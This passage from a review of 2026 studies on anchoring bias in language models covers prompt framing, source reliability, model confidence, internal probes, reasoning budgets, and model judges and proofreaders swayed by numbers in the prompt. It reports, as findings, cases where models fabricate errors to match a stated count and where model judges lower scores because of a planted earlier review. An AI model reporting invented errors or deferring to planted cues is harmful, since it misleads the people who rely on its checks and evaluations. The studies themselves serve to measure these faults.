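|---|---|---|---|
| Shaki and colleagues | A value in code, or the length of another string | −0.06 to 0 | Not tested |
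| Imperatrice and colleagues | The sum of two dice, unconnected with the case | 0.05 | 0.42 |
| *Anchors in the Machine* | Usually a wheel or spinner, then a comparative question | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| Huang and colleagues, two-step questions | A comparative question with no source for the number | 0.28 to 0.62 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Lou and Sun | A hint that may or may not be relevant | 0.45 (GPT-4) | 0.61 |
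| Suri and colleagues | A random number the model picks, then a comparative question | 0.63 (GPT-3.5) | 0.43 |

The effect is smallest when nothing connects the number with the question, and mostly larger when the prompt asks for a comparison or offers a hint. The null result on GPT-3 and the large shifts in later studies therefore don't contradict each other, because the studies tested different things. The question about the bartender's books fits this pattern less well, since its number was supposed to be random. But no model could know how many books John owns, and the effect depends heavily on what a model knows. Bose found a median index of zero on familiar facts and about 0.9 or more on invented quantities.

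These studies differ in more than how they present the number. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) combined nine models, five questions, three anchor distances, three system prompts and two ways of treating outliers. It also presented the anchor in three ways: in a comparative question, embedded in the text, or as an incidental number. This gave 2,430 versions of the same test, any of which a researcher might reasonably have chosen. Across them, the anchoring index ranged from below zero to above 1.

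Vaccaro offers this as an illustration and takes no position on whether anchoring in models is real. Someone who ran a few of these versions could report human-like anchoring, no anchoring or a reversal, and could even find three models from different families that gave the same result. Running another version takes seconds and costs pennies, so researchers can try many prompts and publish the one that gave the result they wanted. Vaccaro proposes that researchers register their models, prompts and analysis in advance and disclose how many prompts they tried beforehand. Registration would make a reported effect more trustworthy, but it wouldn't show whether the model had treated the number as information. Jhang's comparison of random and reliable sources tests that more directly.

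## Experiments that separate anchoring from knowledge, relevance and recall

The training text of language models contains detailed descriptions of the classic anchoring experiments, including the results, so a model that gives a human-like answer may be repeating the literature. A model may also have learned the true value, in which case no anchor will change its answer, or have learned nothing about the quantity, in which case the anchor may be the best clue available. Several studies from 2026 control for at least one of these problems.

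### Models that know the experiment

Bose's benchmark, PsyAgentBench, reruns well-known psychology experiments on models. Bose sees three possible explanations when a model reproduces a human result. The model may respond to the same influence as people, it may have recognised the experiment and given the answer expected of a participant, or it may be reproducing statistics it memorised in training.

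To tell these apart, he varies the prompts. The "named" version presents the task as part of a study on anchoring bias, and the "blind" version presents the same task as a routine estimation exercise. Half of the prompts contain textbook general-knowledge questions, and the other half contain questions about invented commodities, which a model cannot have learned about. Some prompts also begin with a sentence describing the model as either warm and cooperative or sceptical and comfortable disagreeing with others.

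His test of conformity shows why it is worth checking whether naming an experiment changes the result. In Solomon Asch's experiment, people judge which line matches a reference line after several actors have all given the same wrong answer, and about a third of the time they go along with the actors. In the blind version, gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, never gave the group's wrong answer. When the prompt named Asch's experiment, the model gave that answer in 83.3% of trials, after first stating the correct one. A researcher who ran only the named version would have reported a strong human-like effect that was absent from the blind version.

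Familiar content can matter as much as the experiment's name. With the experiment named and the cooperative personality added, Llama 3.3 70B conformed in 46.2% of trials with lines but only 3.8% of trials with invented symbols in their place. We would expect this difference if the model's answers depended on recall of that particular experiment.

Bose ran the anchoring test only on gpt-oss-120B, with 150 to 160 usable answers in each condition. The table gives the median anchoring index.

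| Questions | Prompt names the experiment? | Sceptical personality | No personality | Cooperative personality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | No | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| General knowledge | Yes | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Invented quantities | No | 0.901 | 0.951 | 0.955 |
| Invented quantities | Yes | 0.980 | 1.010 | 1.005 |

Recall of the experiment looks like a poor explanation for this model's answers. If the model had been acting out what it knew about anchoring, naming the experiment should have changed its answers to the general-knowledge questions. Naming it had no effect on those answers and raised the index for invented quantities only slightly. The model might have recognised the experiment even in the blind version, from the comparative question alone, but a model imitating textbook participants would not ignore the anchor completely on general-knowledge questions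 and repeat it on questions about invented quantities.

Bose has proposed, but not yet run, two tests that would strengthen the evidence. One would keep the structure of the famous experiment but omit its name. The other would use the wrong name, for example by describing a conformity task as a study of anchoring.

Averaging both kinds of question together would hide this pattern. In the condition without a personality or a name, the midpoint of the two medians is 0.48, almost the same as the human value of 0.49.

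The zeros are medians too, so a fair number of the general-knowledge answers could have moved without changing them. Bose used medians because 3% to 4% of the answers about invented quantities were enormous. In those cases the anchor was implausibly small, and the model gave an answer many orders of magnitude higher. These answers were evidently based partly on what amount would be plausible, even though the commodity doesn't exist.

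Pagliaro's study of eleven biases in eight models, which Bose cites, also found weak anchoring on factual quantities. The near-total anchoring on invented quantities has less support. It comes from one model at one temperature, and all the questions were about commodities, so it may not carry over to invented people or places.

### How much weight a number deserves

An anchoring index near 1 may reflect extreme bias or a reasonable response to the best clue available. To tell which, we need to know how far the anchor would have moved a sensible judge's estimate.

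The rule for combining a forecaster's own guess with a hint provides a standard. It is easier to use here in terms of variances, which are the squares of the typical errors:

proper weight on the number = P ÷ (P + S)

P is the prior variance, which measures how unsure the judge is before seeing the number. S is the signal variance, which measures how far numbers from that source tend to fall from the truth. As before, the weight is the anchoring index a sensible judge would have. The rule assumes the two errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped.

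Suppose a model has to estimate the yearly output of an invented mineral. Its guesses would typically be off by 1,000 tonnes, so P is 1,000,000. The prompt then gives a figure from a trade ministry whose statistics are typically off by 100 tonnes, so S is 10,000. The proper weight is 1,000,000 ÷ 1,010,000, or 0.99. If one run receives a figure of 400 tonnes and another receives 900, their estimates should differ by 495 tonnes. Even if the ministry's statistics were typically off by 300 tonnes, the proper weight would be 0.92. An index between 0.9 and 1 is therefore about right for a judge who knows almost nothing and takes the number for an ordinary clue.

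Now suppose a random-number generator produces the figure for the same mineral. Its output has no connection with the mineral, which is equivalent to an unlimited S, so the proper weight is 0. The model knows as little about the mineral as before, but it has no reason to follow this number. Moving its estimate by 495 tonnes was good reasoning in the first case but would be anchoring here.

A judge's knowledge also reduces the weight a source should get, however good the source is. If a judge knows the height of Everest to within about 5 metres, P is only 25, and a source that is typically off by 100 metres should get a weight of about 0.002. So both the zeros and the values near one in Bose's table are compatible with faultless reasoning.

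Bose concludes that the model, unlike people, doesn't rely partially on an anchor when it has partial knowledge. His data don't establish this, because he only used questions that the model could answer or that nobody could. The model might still rely partially on anchors for questions in between. He says that separating bias from rational use of the number would require questions about which the model has varying amounts of knowledge.

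### The same number from two sources

An experiment based on the formula would keep the number the same and change only its source. If a model weighs numbers sensibly, switching from a reliable source to a random one should remove the effect. Jhang built his test around this comparison. He describes AnchorBench, a 2026 benchmark by Borjigin and colleagues, as the work most relevant to his design, because it separates plausible anchors from irrelevant ones across several ways of putting them into a prompt. But a number's plausibility is different from its relevance, since a random generator can produce a plausible number and a good reference book can contain an absurd misprint.

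Jhang published his plan and hypotheses in October 2026, before collecting the main data. He took 30 of his 50 questions from Huang and colleagues' set and wrote the other 20 himself. Each high anchor was 1.5 times the true value, and each low anchor was the true value divided by 1.5. When the number came from the random-number generator, the prompt also asked whether the true value was higher or lower.

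He measured the shift with a logarithmic anchoring index:

log index = [ln(estimate after high anchor) − ln(estimate after low anchor)] ÷ [ln(high anchor) − ln(low anchor)]

Here ln is the natural logarithm, which turns ratios into differences. If the true value is 600, the anchors are 400 and 900. If a model answers 500 after the low anchor and 720 after the high one, its estimate rises by a factor of 1.44, while the anchor rises by a factor of 2.25. The log index is 0.365 ÷ 0.811, or 0.45, which is close to the ordinary index of 0.44.

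The two indices differ when a model's answers are far from the truth. Suppose another model's answers are about ten times larger, at 5,000 and 7,200. The anchors have changed its estimate by the same factor, so the log index is still 0.45, but the ordinary index is 2,200 ÷ 500, or 4.4. A few such answers could dominate an average of ordinary indices over many questions. The log index avoids this, though it treats a change from 5 to 10 as equal to one from 5 million to 10 million, which may not suit every use.

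Jhang defines "source selectivity" as the index for the reliable source minus the index for the random generator. If a model scores 0.7 for the reliable source and 0 for the generator, its selectivity is 0.7, and it is responding to the source. If it scores 0.7 for both, its selectivity is 0, and it is following numbers wherever they come from. But a model that knows all the answers will score 0 for both, so its selectivity will also be 0. Selectivity can therefore be interpreted only alongside the two indices.

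High selectivity doesn't guarantee accurate answers either. The "reliable" numbers in this experiment were always wrong by a factor of 1.5, so a model that relied on them moved away from the truth whenever its own answer was better. Jhang notes that a model that can already give the exact answer may reasonably ignore both sources.

The numbers were presented as the output of a random generator, but every one lay within a factor of 1.5 of the true answer. A real generator would seldom come that close to a river's length or a country's harvest. A model sees only one question at a time, so it can't notice this pattern, but if it has a rough idea of the answer, it may find the number suspiciously close. Numbers spread over a much wider range would be more convincing, and would also show whether a model resists anchors that are far from the truth.

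### Results after screening for known answers

Before the main experiment, Jhang gave each model ten practice questions, partly to see whether it already knew the answers. After this known-truth screening, he still collected answers from OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and from Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at both low and high reasoning settings, but he didn't use them to test his anchoring hypotheses. GPT-6.1 Sol had a small average index for random numbers. Without the screening, that might have been mistaken for resistance to anchoring, when the model may simply have known the facts.

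The screening did not rule out anchoring tests for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 or gpt-oss-120b. Both models had small average indices for random numbers (0.039 for gpt-oss-120b), and neither model's shift was statistically significant.

These results don't show that the two models are free of anchoring. Jhang set 0.10 as the smallest index that matters, so a claim of no meaningful effect requires evidence that the true index is below 0.10. If a study found an index of 0.04 with a margin of error from −0.06 to 0.14, the true index could be zero, but it could also be 0.12, which is above the threshold. Only a narrower margin, such as 0.00 to 0.08, would justify saying that any effect is too small to matter. Jhang states that his non-significant results do not establish equivalence in this sense.

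Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba that he ran without its reasoning mode, behaved very differently. Its average index for random numbers was about 0.946, meaning that its estimates moved almost as far as the anchors did. This happened even though the questions had factual answers and the prompt described the number as irrelevant.

This is probably the clearest case of anchoring in a language model so far. The generator's number deserved no weight, however limited Qwen3-8B's knowledge was, so the defence available for Bose's invented quantities doesn't apply here. The model may have been responding to the comparative question, which still implies that the number is relevant, or it may have failed to process the description of the number's source. Either would be a fault in practice. The result is only descriptive, though, because Jhang kept this model as a benchmark and planned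 no formal tests on it.

The answer format also changed the size of the effect. Besides asking for a single number, Jhang asked each model for five estimates with weights and took their weighted average. With the weighted average, the index fell from 0.946 to 0.338 for Qwen3-8B but rose from 0.039 to 0.197 for gpt-oss-120b.

A rise of that size could occur even in a model that would always answer correctly if asked for one value. Suppose the correct value is 600, but the model has to fill five places and puts the anchor in one of them with a weight of 0.2. Its average will be 560 after an anchor of 400 and 660 after an anchor of 900, which gives a log index of 0.20. We can't tell from the averages alone whether gpt-oss-120b did this. The same request may weaken the anchor's effect on a model that would otherwise repeat it, because the model may add other values. In a pilot with GPT-4o-mini,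 Jhang also found that the shift between high and low anchors fell from 3.27 percentage points to 0.87 when the answer scale ran from 0 to 13 instead of 0 to 100. The pilot had only four problems per condition, so chance could explain the change.

### Confidence matters more than being right

Known-truth screening assumes that knowledge of the answer protects a model from anchoring. Owusu and Feldman (2026), in *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, tested whether the protection comes from the knowledge itself or only from the confidence that accompanies it.

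The study used six small open-weight models from the Llama and Qwen families. Two were base models, which have learned only to continue text, two had further training to follow instructions, and two were distilled models, trained to imitate the larger reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The 50 questions came from a public collection of human anchoring experiments. One asks how old Mahatma Gandhi was when he died, after a sentence stating that a slot machine stopped on 64 or 79. Each model assigned probabilities to the same nine answers with and without that sentence.

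Owusu and Feldman measured a model's certainty and accuracy without an anchor. They measured certainty by the highest probability the model gave to any answer, and accuracy by how far its average answer was from the truth. To measure the anchor's effect, they used the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability. If the probabilities of three options change from 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 to 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, the absolute changes are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, and the distance is 0.2, which means a fifth of the probability has moved from some answers to others.

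Anchors moved less probability when the model was more certain. For each standard deviation increase in certainty, the distance was about 0.04 smaller. Accuracy had no detectable effect after controlling for certainty. The slot machine's number would therefore sway a model that was confidently wrong about Gandhi's age about as much as one that was confidently right. The result held when Owusu and Feldman expanded the set to 99 questions.

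This exposes a gap in known-truth screening. A question passes the screen when the model is confidently wrong about it, but the model is still unlikely to move, because P in the formula measures how unsure the judge feels, not how wrong they are. To tell whether a low index means resistance, researchers need the spread of the model's unanchored answers as well as their accuracy. If the anchor came from a reliable source, confidence in a wrong answer would be a weakness, although an anchoring test would count it as a success.

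Arithmetic may explain part of the link between a model's certainty and its resistance to anchors. Suppose a sentence about a slot machine doubles the odds a model gives to the anchor's value over the alternative. If the model had split its probability evenly between the two, the anchor's share rises from 50% to about 67%, a shift of 17 percentage points. If the model had given the anchor's value only 5%, that rises to about 9.5%, a shift of 4.5 points. The sentence has the same effect on the odds in both cases, but the more confident model appears more resistant. Anchors also move people's estimates further when their judgements are imprecise.

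Even so, the slot machine's number should get no weight at any level of certainty, and models that followed the formula would ignore it even when uncertain. Actual models behave more as if the number were a weak clue, relying on it more when they have little other information.

The distance counts movement in any direction, so it is a loose measure of anchoring. Owusu and Feldman checked the direction separately. In base models, at least 92% of shifts went towards the anchor. In instruction-trained models, 78% to 86% of shifts went towards high anchors, but only 50% to 64% went towards low ones. Random drift would produce 50%. So in those models, much of the apparent effect of low anchors may be instability caused by adding any sentence to the prompt. High anchors also had a larger effect overall, as they did in the experiment where people priced an annoying noise.

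Training changed how well a model's certainty predicted its resistance to the anchor. Certainty predicted resistance within each of the two base models, but predicted almost nothing when their results were combined, apparently because their confidence levels are on different scales. The link was stronger in the instruction-trained and distilled models. All six models have only 7 or 8 billion parameters and chose from a fixed list, so larger models that write their own answers may behave differently. A follow-up paper, *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, investigates which parts of such models carry the anchor's influence.

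### An invented quantity with a random number

Bose and Jhang both tested gpt-oss-120b, and their results appear far apart. The index was 0.90 to 1.01 for Bose's invented quantities and 0.039 for Jhang's random numbers. The comparison is rough because one figure is a median of ordinary indices, the other is an average of logarithmic ones, and the model ran on different services. But the difference in calculation is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

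Unlike Bose's invented questions, Jhang's had real answers, which the model might know, and the number came from a source that made it irrelevant. Either difference could explain the low index. Bose's result for general knowledge shows that asking about real facts can be enough to bring the index to zero. The known-truth screening did not stop Jhang's test of this model, which suggests that the model didn't know all the answers, but it may still have been confident about them.

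The missing test would combine an invented quantity with a plainly random number. The model could not have learned the answer in training, and the anchor would carry no information about it. If the index fell from about 0.95 to nearly 0, that would support the view that gpt-oss-120b uses a number when it might be evidence and otherwise disregards it. If the index stayed high, the model would be following a number that the prompt had described as meaningless, as Qwen3-8B did.

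The question about the bartender's books comes closest among earlier experiments, but the range the experimenters chose for its random number may have looked like a hint.

Completely unfamiliar quantities would create another difficulty. If a model has no basis for estimating how many tonnes of an invented mineral a country exports, the random number is as good a guess as any other. The test needs to use an invented example of something familiar, such as a made-up village bakery, and have the model estimate how many people work there.

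Suppose a model's answers without an anchor centre on 8 and mostly fall between 3 and 20. The prompt then includes either 4 or 40, drawn from a random number generator. The model should still answer about 8 in both cases, which gives an index of 0. If it answered 5 with the low anchor and 30 with the high one, the ordinary index would be 25 ÷ 36, or 0.69, and neither knowledge of the true value nor a reasonable use of evidence could explain the shift.

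## What internal measurements and reasoning budgets add

Psychologists see only a participant's answer and whatever the participant says about it, which is partly why they still argue over how anchoring works. With open-weight models, researchers can read the probability of every possible answer, copy internal values from one run into another, and count the tokens of reasoning the model writes before answering.

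### Probabilities and parts of the prompt

*Anchors in the Machine* calculated expected answers from the probabilities of all whole percentages and found that the shifts depended heavily on the question. Llama-2-7B's expected answer rose by 53 points between anchors of 30 and 85 on a question about EU countries in the United Nations, but fell by 6 points between anchors of 10 and 65 on one about English-speaking countries. On the original question about African countries, it rose from 0.1% to 63%, which is more than the distance between the anchors. The paper suggests that the model may have seen the experiment in training. That is possible, but the model did not reproduce the published medians of 25% and 45%.

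The paper also estimates how much the anchor itself contributed. It divides the prompt into four fields, one of which is the anchor. For each of the eight combinations of the other three, it measures how much including the anchor changes the logarithm of an answer's probability. The average of these eight changes is the anchor's Banzhaf value for that answer. (The paper originally called these Shapley values, a related measure that weights the combinations unequally.) The paper then averages the values over all 101 answers and subtracts the low anchor's result from the high anchor's. A difference of 2.45 corresponds to a factor of about 11.5 in probability.

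| Model and question | Anchors | Rise in expected answer, in points | High anchor's contribution minus low anchor's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, South American countries | 10 and 65 | 28.7 | 2.45 |
| Gemma-2B, French-speaking countries | 35 and 90 | 35.7 | 0.00 |
| Phi-2, English-speaking countries | 10 and 65 | 2.1 | 1.27 |
| GPT-Neo-125M, EU countries | 10 and 65 | 9.9 | −0.30 |

The shift in a model's answers often doesn't match the anchor's measured contribution. Gemma-2B's largest shift came with no difference in the anchor's contribution, and GPT-Neo's answers rose even though the high anchor contributed less than the low one. One likely reason is that the contribution is averaged over high and low answers, so it doesn't show whether the anchor raised or lowered them. That makes it a poor check on whether a shift is anchoring. The paper didn't examine what happens inside the models,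 so it makes no claim about mechanism.

### Copying internal values between runs

A language model processes its prompt in a stack of layers, and each layer updates a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Huang and colleagues used activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another, to look for the anchor's influence. They tested the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B on ten questions where it had already shown anchoring. Six were two-step questions and four included an unrelated number.

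Each test takes three runs. In the clean run, the model reads the whole prompt and the researchers save its activations. In the corrupted run, they add noise to the tokens of interest, such as the anchor, the words "higher" and "lower", and the subject of the question. In the restored run, they keep the noise but copy back the clean activation for one token at one layer. If the answer returns to normal, the model was using that token's information at that layer. They measure this as:

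recovery = D(clean, corrupted) − D(clean, restored)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is calculated by multiplying each answer's clean probability by the natural logarithm of the ratio of that probability to the same answer's probability in the other set, then adding the results. Suppose two answers have clean probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Noise changes them to 0.5 and 0.5, which gives a D of 0.193. Restoring one activation changes them to 0.7 and 0.3, which reduces D to 0.026. The recovery is this reduction of 0.167, which is most of the divergence the noise caused.

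The anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" mattered only before the middle layers, and no more than the subject of the final question did. The model's own first answer, "higher" or "lower", hardly mattered. This counts against the idea that the model shifts its estimate to stay consistent with that answer.

Huang and colleagues call the effect shallow, which may suggest more than their experiment shows. As a prompt passes through the layers, later tokens pick up information from earlier ones. Once they have picked up the anchor, restoring the anchor's own activations changes nothing. The early layers might therefore look important for any number a model uses, relevant or not. The researchers also didn't run the test on questions where the model had resisted the anchor, so there is nothing to compare the pattern with.

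### Pathways for high and low anchors

*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* traces the connections between parts of the network. It uses 100 questions and four models, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. In the control prompts, a string of Xs with the same number of tokens replaces the slot machine's number. The anchor's effect is a change in this score:

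score = logit of the correct option − logit of the anchor option

A logit is the raw value a model gives an option before converting the values into probabilities. Suppose the correct option has a logit of 4 and the anchor option has a logit of 1 under the control prompt, and the slot machine's number changes them to 3.5 and 2.5. The score, which is the difference between the two logits, falls from 3 to 1, although the correct option still has the higher logit.

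The score fell for both anchors in all four models, with average drops of between 0.12 and 7.10. Expected values also moved towards the anchors. The options run from the low anchor to the high one, so the two shifts together give a rough anchoring index. The index is about 0.34 for instruction-tuned Qwen, 0.25 for base Qwen and less than 0.1 for both versions of Llama.

These results depend on the format. With nine options, instruction-tuned Qwen moved in the expected direction after both anchors on 66% of the questions. With two options, it did so on only 2%, and high anchors lowered its expected answer by 42% of the range. The slot machine's number also reappears among the options, so a model may favour that option simply because it matches, which could not happen in an open question.

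To find the pathways, the researchers ranked the connections by their estimated contribution to the fall in the score. They then reran the control prompt, keeping only the top-ranked connections as they were and replacing everything else with values from the anchored run.

faithfulness = (score with the selected connections kept − anchored score) ÷ (control score − anchored score)

If the control score is 3, the anchored score is 1, and keeping 5% of the connections gives 2.8, the faithfulness is 0.9, so those connections account for most of the anchor's effect on the score. Random sets of the same size had a faithfulness of about 0.

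High and low anchors shared about two thirds of their top 5% of connections. Connections selected with one anchor also worked for the other, with an average faithfulness between 0.72 and 0.99. So each model seems to process high and low anchors through mainly the same connections.

Base and instruction-tuned versions of a model shared nearly as many connections, but one version's top connections were a less reliable substitute for the other's. For low anchors, base Qwen's own top connections had a faithfulness of 0.92, while those selected in the instruction-tuned version had 0.29. For high anchors, the substitution mostly worked well. A developer who weakened these connections in a base model would have to test the model again after instruction tuning.

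The pathways were also concentrated at different depths, in earlier layers in Llama and in middle to late layers in Qwen. The early-layer result from activation patching came from a Llama model, so it may not apply to language models in general.

None of this can show whether the number should have influenced the answer. Patching would trace the path of a relevant figure, such as one from a trade ministry, from prompt to answer just as easily. We know the influence was unreasonable here because the number in the prompt came from a slot machine.

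Researchers would learn more about bias from internal measurements if they combined them with Jhang's comparison of random and reliable sources. If the same connections carried the number equally well from both, the source would probably have no effect on how the model uses the number.

### Reasoning budgets

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and users can often limit how many tokens this takes. If anchoring is a quick reaction that careful thought corrects, as one popular account of human bias holds, longer reasoning should weaken it. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested this on seven models from four families, using 30 decision scenarios that covered six biases. Five of the scenarios tested anchoring. Each of these had a version with the anchor and one without, and the models chose from 7 or 11 numbered options.

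The limits he requested poorly predicted how much the models reasoned. The table shows the average number of reasoning tokens per answer.

| Model | Limit of 0 | Limit of 1,024 | Limit of 4,096 | Limit of 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 437 | 575 | 620 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 | 116 | 118 | 118 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,188 | 1,555 | 1,605 | 1,617 |
| Qwen3, reasoning version | 1,074 | 1,321 | 1,440 | 1,436 |

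Only Claude reasoned much longer when the limit was raised. GPT-5.1 reasoned for about the same length at every limit above zero. Reasoning could not be turned off in the other two models, and they often exceeded the limit. Kraishan therefore compared the models' answers with the number of tokens they actually used.

All seven models moved towards the anchor, by 0.163 of the scale on average, or about 1.6 steps on a scale with 11 options. More reasoning did not reliably reduce the shift, but five scenarios are too few to rule out a modest benefit. The results hint slightly at one, since Qwen3's reasoning version shifted least, by 0.11, and Claude without reasoning shifted most, by 0.20. Kraishan's main comparison between reasoning and non-reasoning models also pools anchoring with five other biases, four of which ran against the human direction in every model.

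He also added an instruction to restate every number in the prompt before answering. This reduced anchoring in all five scenarios and in five of the seven models. The average reduction was 0.015, about a tenth of the anchoring effect, and it just missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). The instruction is easy enough to add that it is worth testing on more questions, but even if the benefit is real, most of the anchoring would remain.

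### Why earlier studies found a benefit

Jhang notes that earlier results conflict. Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, reported that reasoning models anchor less in price negotiations. They had pairs of models haggle over 161 items from an online marketplace, and in some runs told the seller to open above its target price. They measured how much worse the buyer then did in points, where one point is the gap between the buyer's target price and the most it should pay.

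The high opening offer lowered Qwen2.5's score by 0.41 points but lowered the score of QwQ, a reasoning model built on it, by only 0.26. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 dropped 0.40, about the same as GPT-4o's 0.38. It did better than GPT-4o only when told about the seller's tactic, dropping 0.20 compared with 0.32.

An opening offer is an informative anchor, since it gives some indication of what the seller hopes to get. The final price also depends on bargaining skill, and both reasoning models got better prices even when the seller had no instruction to open high. QwQ also differs from Qwen2.5 in its training, so the length of its reasoning may not be what helped. Kraishan's comparisons for Claude and GPT-5.1 avoid this problem by switching reasoning on and off in the same model.

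Huang and colleagues also found the lowest anchoring indices in reasoning models on two-step questions. On questions with unrelated numbers, the reasoning model Qwen3-235B did best of all models tested, but DeepSeek-R1 did no better than GPT-4o. The researchers' prompt asking models to set their own criteria first also had mixed results. On two-step questions, it reduced the share anchored from 38% to 19% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 43% to 35% for Qwen2.5-7B. On questions with an unrelated number, the share rose from 29% to 33% for Llama and from 35% to 50% for Qwen2.5. The prompt also told models to look beyond any reference value given, so these results don't isolate the effect of extra reasoning.

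Simply comparing long and short reasoning can also mislead. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values influence their answers, found that longer reasoning was associated with less bias on eight of nine estimation questions in Claude Opus 4.7. The paper warns against concluding that reasoning helped. Its questions have a threshold with a "bad" side, and most models reason for longer when their first estimate is on that side. Starting there is also associated with lower measured bias, probably because later estimates stay close to the first. The starting estimate could therefore explain both the longer reasoning and the lower bias. Kraishan's results for DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 have a related weakness, since those models largely set their own reasoning length.

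The content of the reasoning is also hard to interpret. Huang and colleagues found that the anchor appeared less often in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on questions where the model resisted anchoring. This seems at odds with the small benefit from Kraishan's instruction to restate every number. The findings could both be right if a model without that instruction tends to discuss numbers it is already treating as relevant. But a number can also influence an answer without appearing in the reasoning. Kraishan cites research in which reasoning models usually did not mention the hints that had swayed them. Similarly, most of the Virginia students whose estimates rose after they saw a number said it had no effect on them.

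## Numbers that sway models in realistic work

Prompts written at work contain many numbers, most of them there for a reason. An editor passes on the score from the last review, a manager suggests a price, or a seller makes an opening offer. Recent studies have found that numbers like these sway models that grade, proofread, set prices and haggle, often strongly. But a sensible person would also give most of these numbers some weight, and one was practically an instruction. The studies are therefore better evidence that models readily defer to what is in a prompt than that irrelevant numbers sway them, which is the effect Tversky and Kahneman tested in people with their wheel.

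### Counts that the prompt states as fact

Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, tested six models as proofreaders on 123 four-sentence passages from a grammar-correction dataset. A human annotator had counted three to seven errors in each passage. In one prompt, Yang asked only whether the text had errors. In three others, Yang stated that it had "exactly" a certain number of errors and told the model to find them. The stated number was either correct, two too high or two too low.

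The high and low prompts differ only in the number of errors they mention, and the two numbers are four apart. A model's anchoring index is therefore the change in its reported count between the two prompts, divided by four. The index was between 0.82 and 0.94 for two GPT and two Claude models, far above the typical human value of 0.49, and about 0.05 or less for two Gemini models.

The high values are weak evidence of bias. A proofreader whose client says that a text has exactly six errors has good reason to keep looking until they have listed six. Yang notes that the experiment can't separate anchoring from following instructions or copying the number. The low values for Gemini are also hard to interpret, because both models reported two or three errors too few with every prompt.

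Following the prompt caused mistakes. In one passage with four errors, GPT-4o found only one when the prompt gave no number. When the prompt gave the number as six, GPT-4o listed the same error and five false ones, including four nonexistent spaces before punctuation marks. A good proofreader would have reported finding fewer than six errors.

An evaluation that compares only the number of errors would miss this. If a passage has four errors and a model reports four imaginary ones, its count is perfect. When the prompt gave the true number, GPT-5.4's counting score rose from 0.58 to 0.99 out of 1, while its score for identifying the right errors stayed near 0.20. In a second test, models also wrote corrected versions of 83 passages. Giving them the true number raised the average counting score by 0.22 but the score for the corrections by only 0.04. Such cues already appear in evaluations.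 Yang points to a 2024 competition on errors in clinical notes, where the prompt for the GPT-4 baseline stated that each note had at most one error.

### Scores and labels from an earlier review

A model judge is a language model that scores the work of another model or a person. Developers often use one in a loop where the judge scores a draft, another model revises it, and the judge scores the new version. If the old score stays in the prompt, it may influence the new one. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, using eight models and 20 texts: summaries, code reviews, creative writing and answers to factual questions.

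The judges scored each text from 0 to 5, and a score of at least 4 counted as acceptance. They saw the same texts in all three conditions. In the first, the prompt gave no history. In the second, it described the text as a revision. In the third, it also included an attempt number and an earlier score, which the researchers had drawn at random from 0 to just under 4. The table compares the results with the full history to those with no history.

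| Model judge | Change in average score | Change in share of texts accepted, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

The score differs from zero by more than its margin of error for every model except Llama-3.1-8B. The average drop was about 0.05 points for code reviews and about 0.3 for the other kinds of text.

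The earlier score was random, but the judges couldn't know this because the prompt presented it as genuine. To them, the score was weakly informative. Similarly, a teacher who learns that a colleague failed the first draft of an essay may reasonably look harder for faults in the second.

Kapetanovic and colleagues also warn that their comparison does not isolate the effect of the earlier score, since the full history adds an attempt number and changes the layout. Every earlier score was also below the pass mark, so the experiment had no high anchors. The judges may have followed the score or responded to the news that the text had failed before.

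Two smaller tests with GPT-4.1 isolated the effect of the earlier score by varying it while keeping the rest of the history the same. The model gave one piece of creative writing an average of 5.00 with no history, 4.80 when it was presented as a revision and 4.36 with the full history. Whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9 made almost no difference. But on a summary, each extra point in the earlier score raised the new score by about 0.27 points, an anchoring index of 0.27.

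For the summary, the researchers also tried an instruction to disregard earlier scores and other history. This reduced the index to about zero, but the full history still lowered the average score by 0.46 points, compared with 0.43 without the instruction. The instruction apparently removed the part of the effect that most resembles anchoring, but not the rest. Asking for a step-by-step analysis increased the index to 0.51 and the drop to 0.63 points. Each of these tests used a single text, so the results may not hold for other texts.

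Old labels can have a similar effect. Kapetanovic and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to review 441 messages that an automatic classifier had sorted into three categories. The classifier had got 222 of them wrong, and GPT-4.1 labelled 21.6% of these correctly when it couldn't see the old label but only 11.3% when it could. For the 219 messages that the classifier had got right, the researchers supplied a wrong label, which lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%. When they told it to disregard the history, its accuracy on these messages was 74.4% with or without the wrong label.

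Losing half of the corrections is less alarming than it sounds, because GPT-4.1 saw only wrong labels in these tests. The published rates imply that without any label it was right on about 49% of all 441 messages, no more often than the classifier. A reviewer with that accuracy should take the classifier's labels seriously. Doing so would probably have helped on the messages where they were right, had the study shown GPT-4.1 those labels.

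### Prices that somebody suggests

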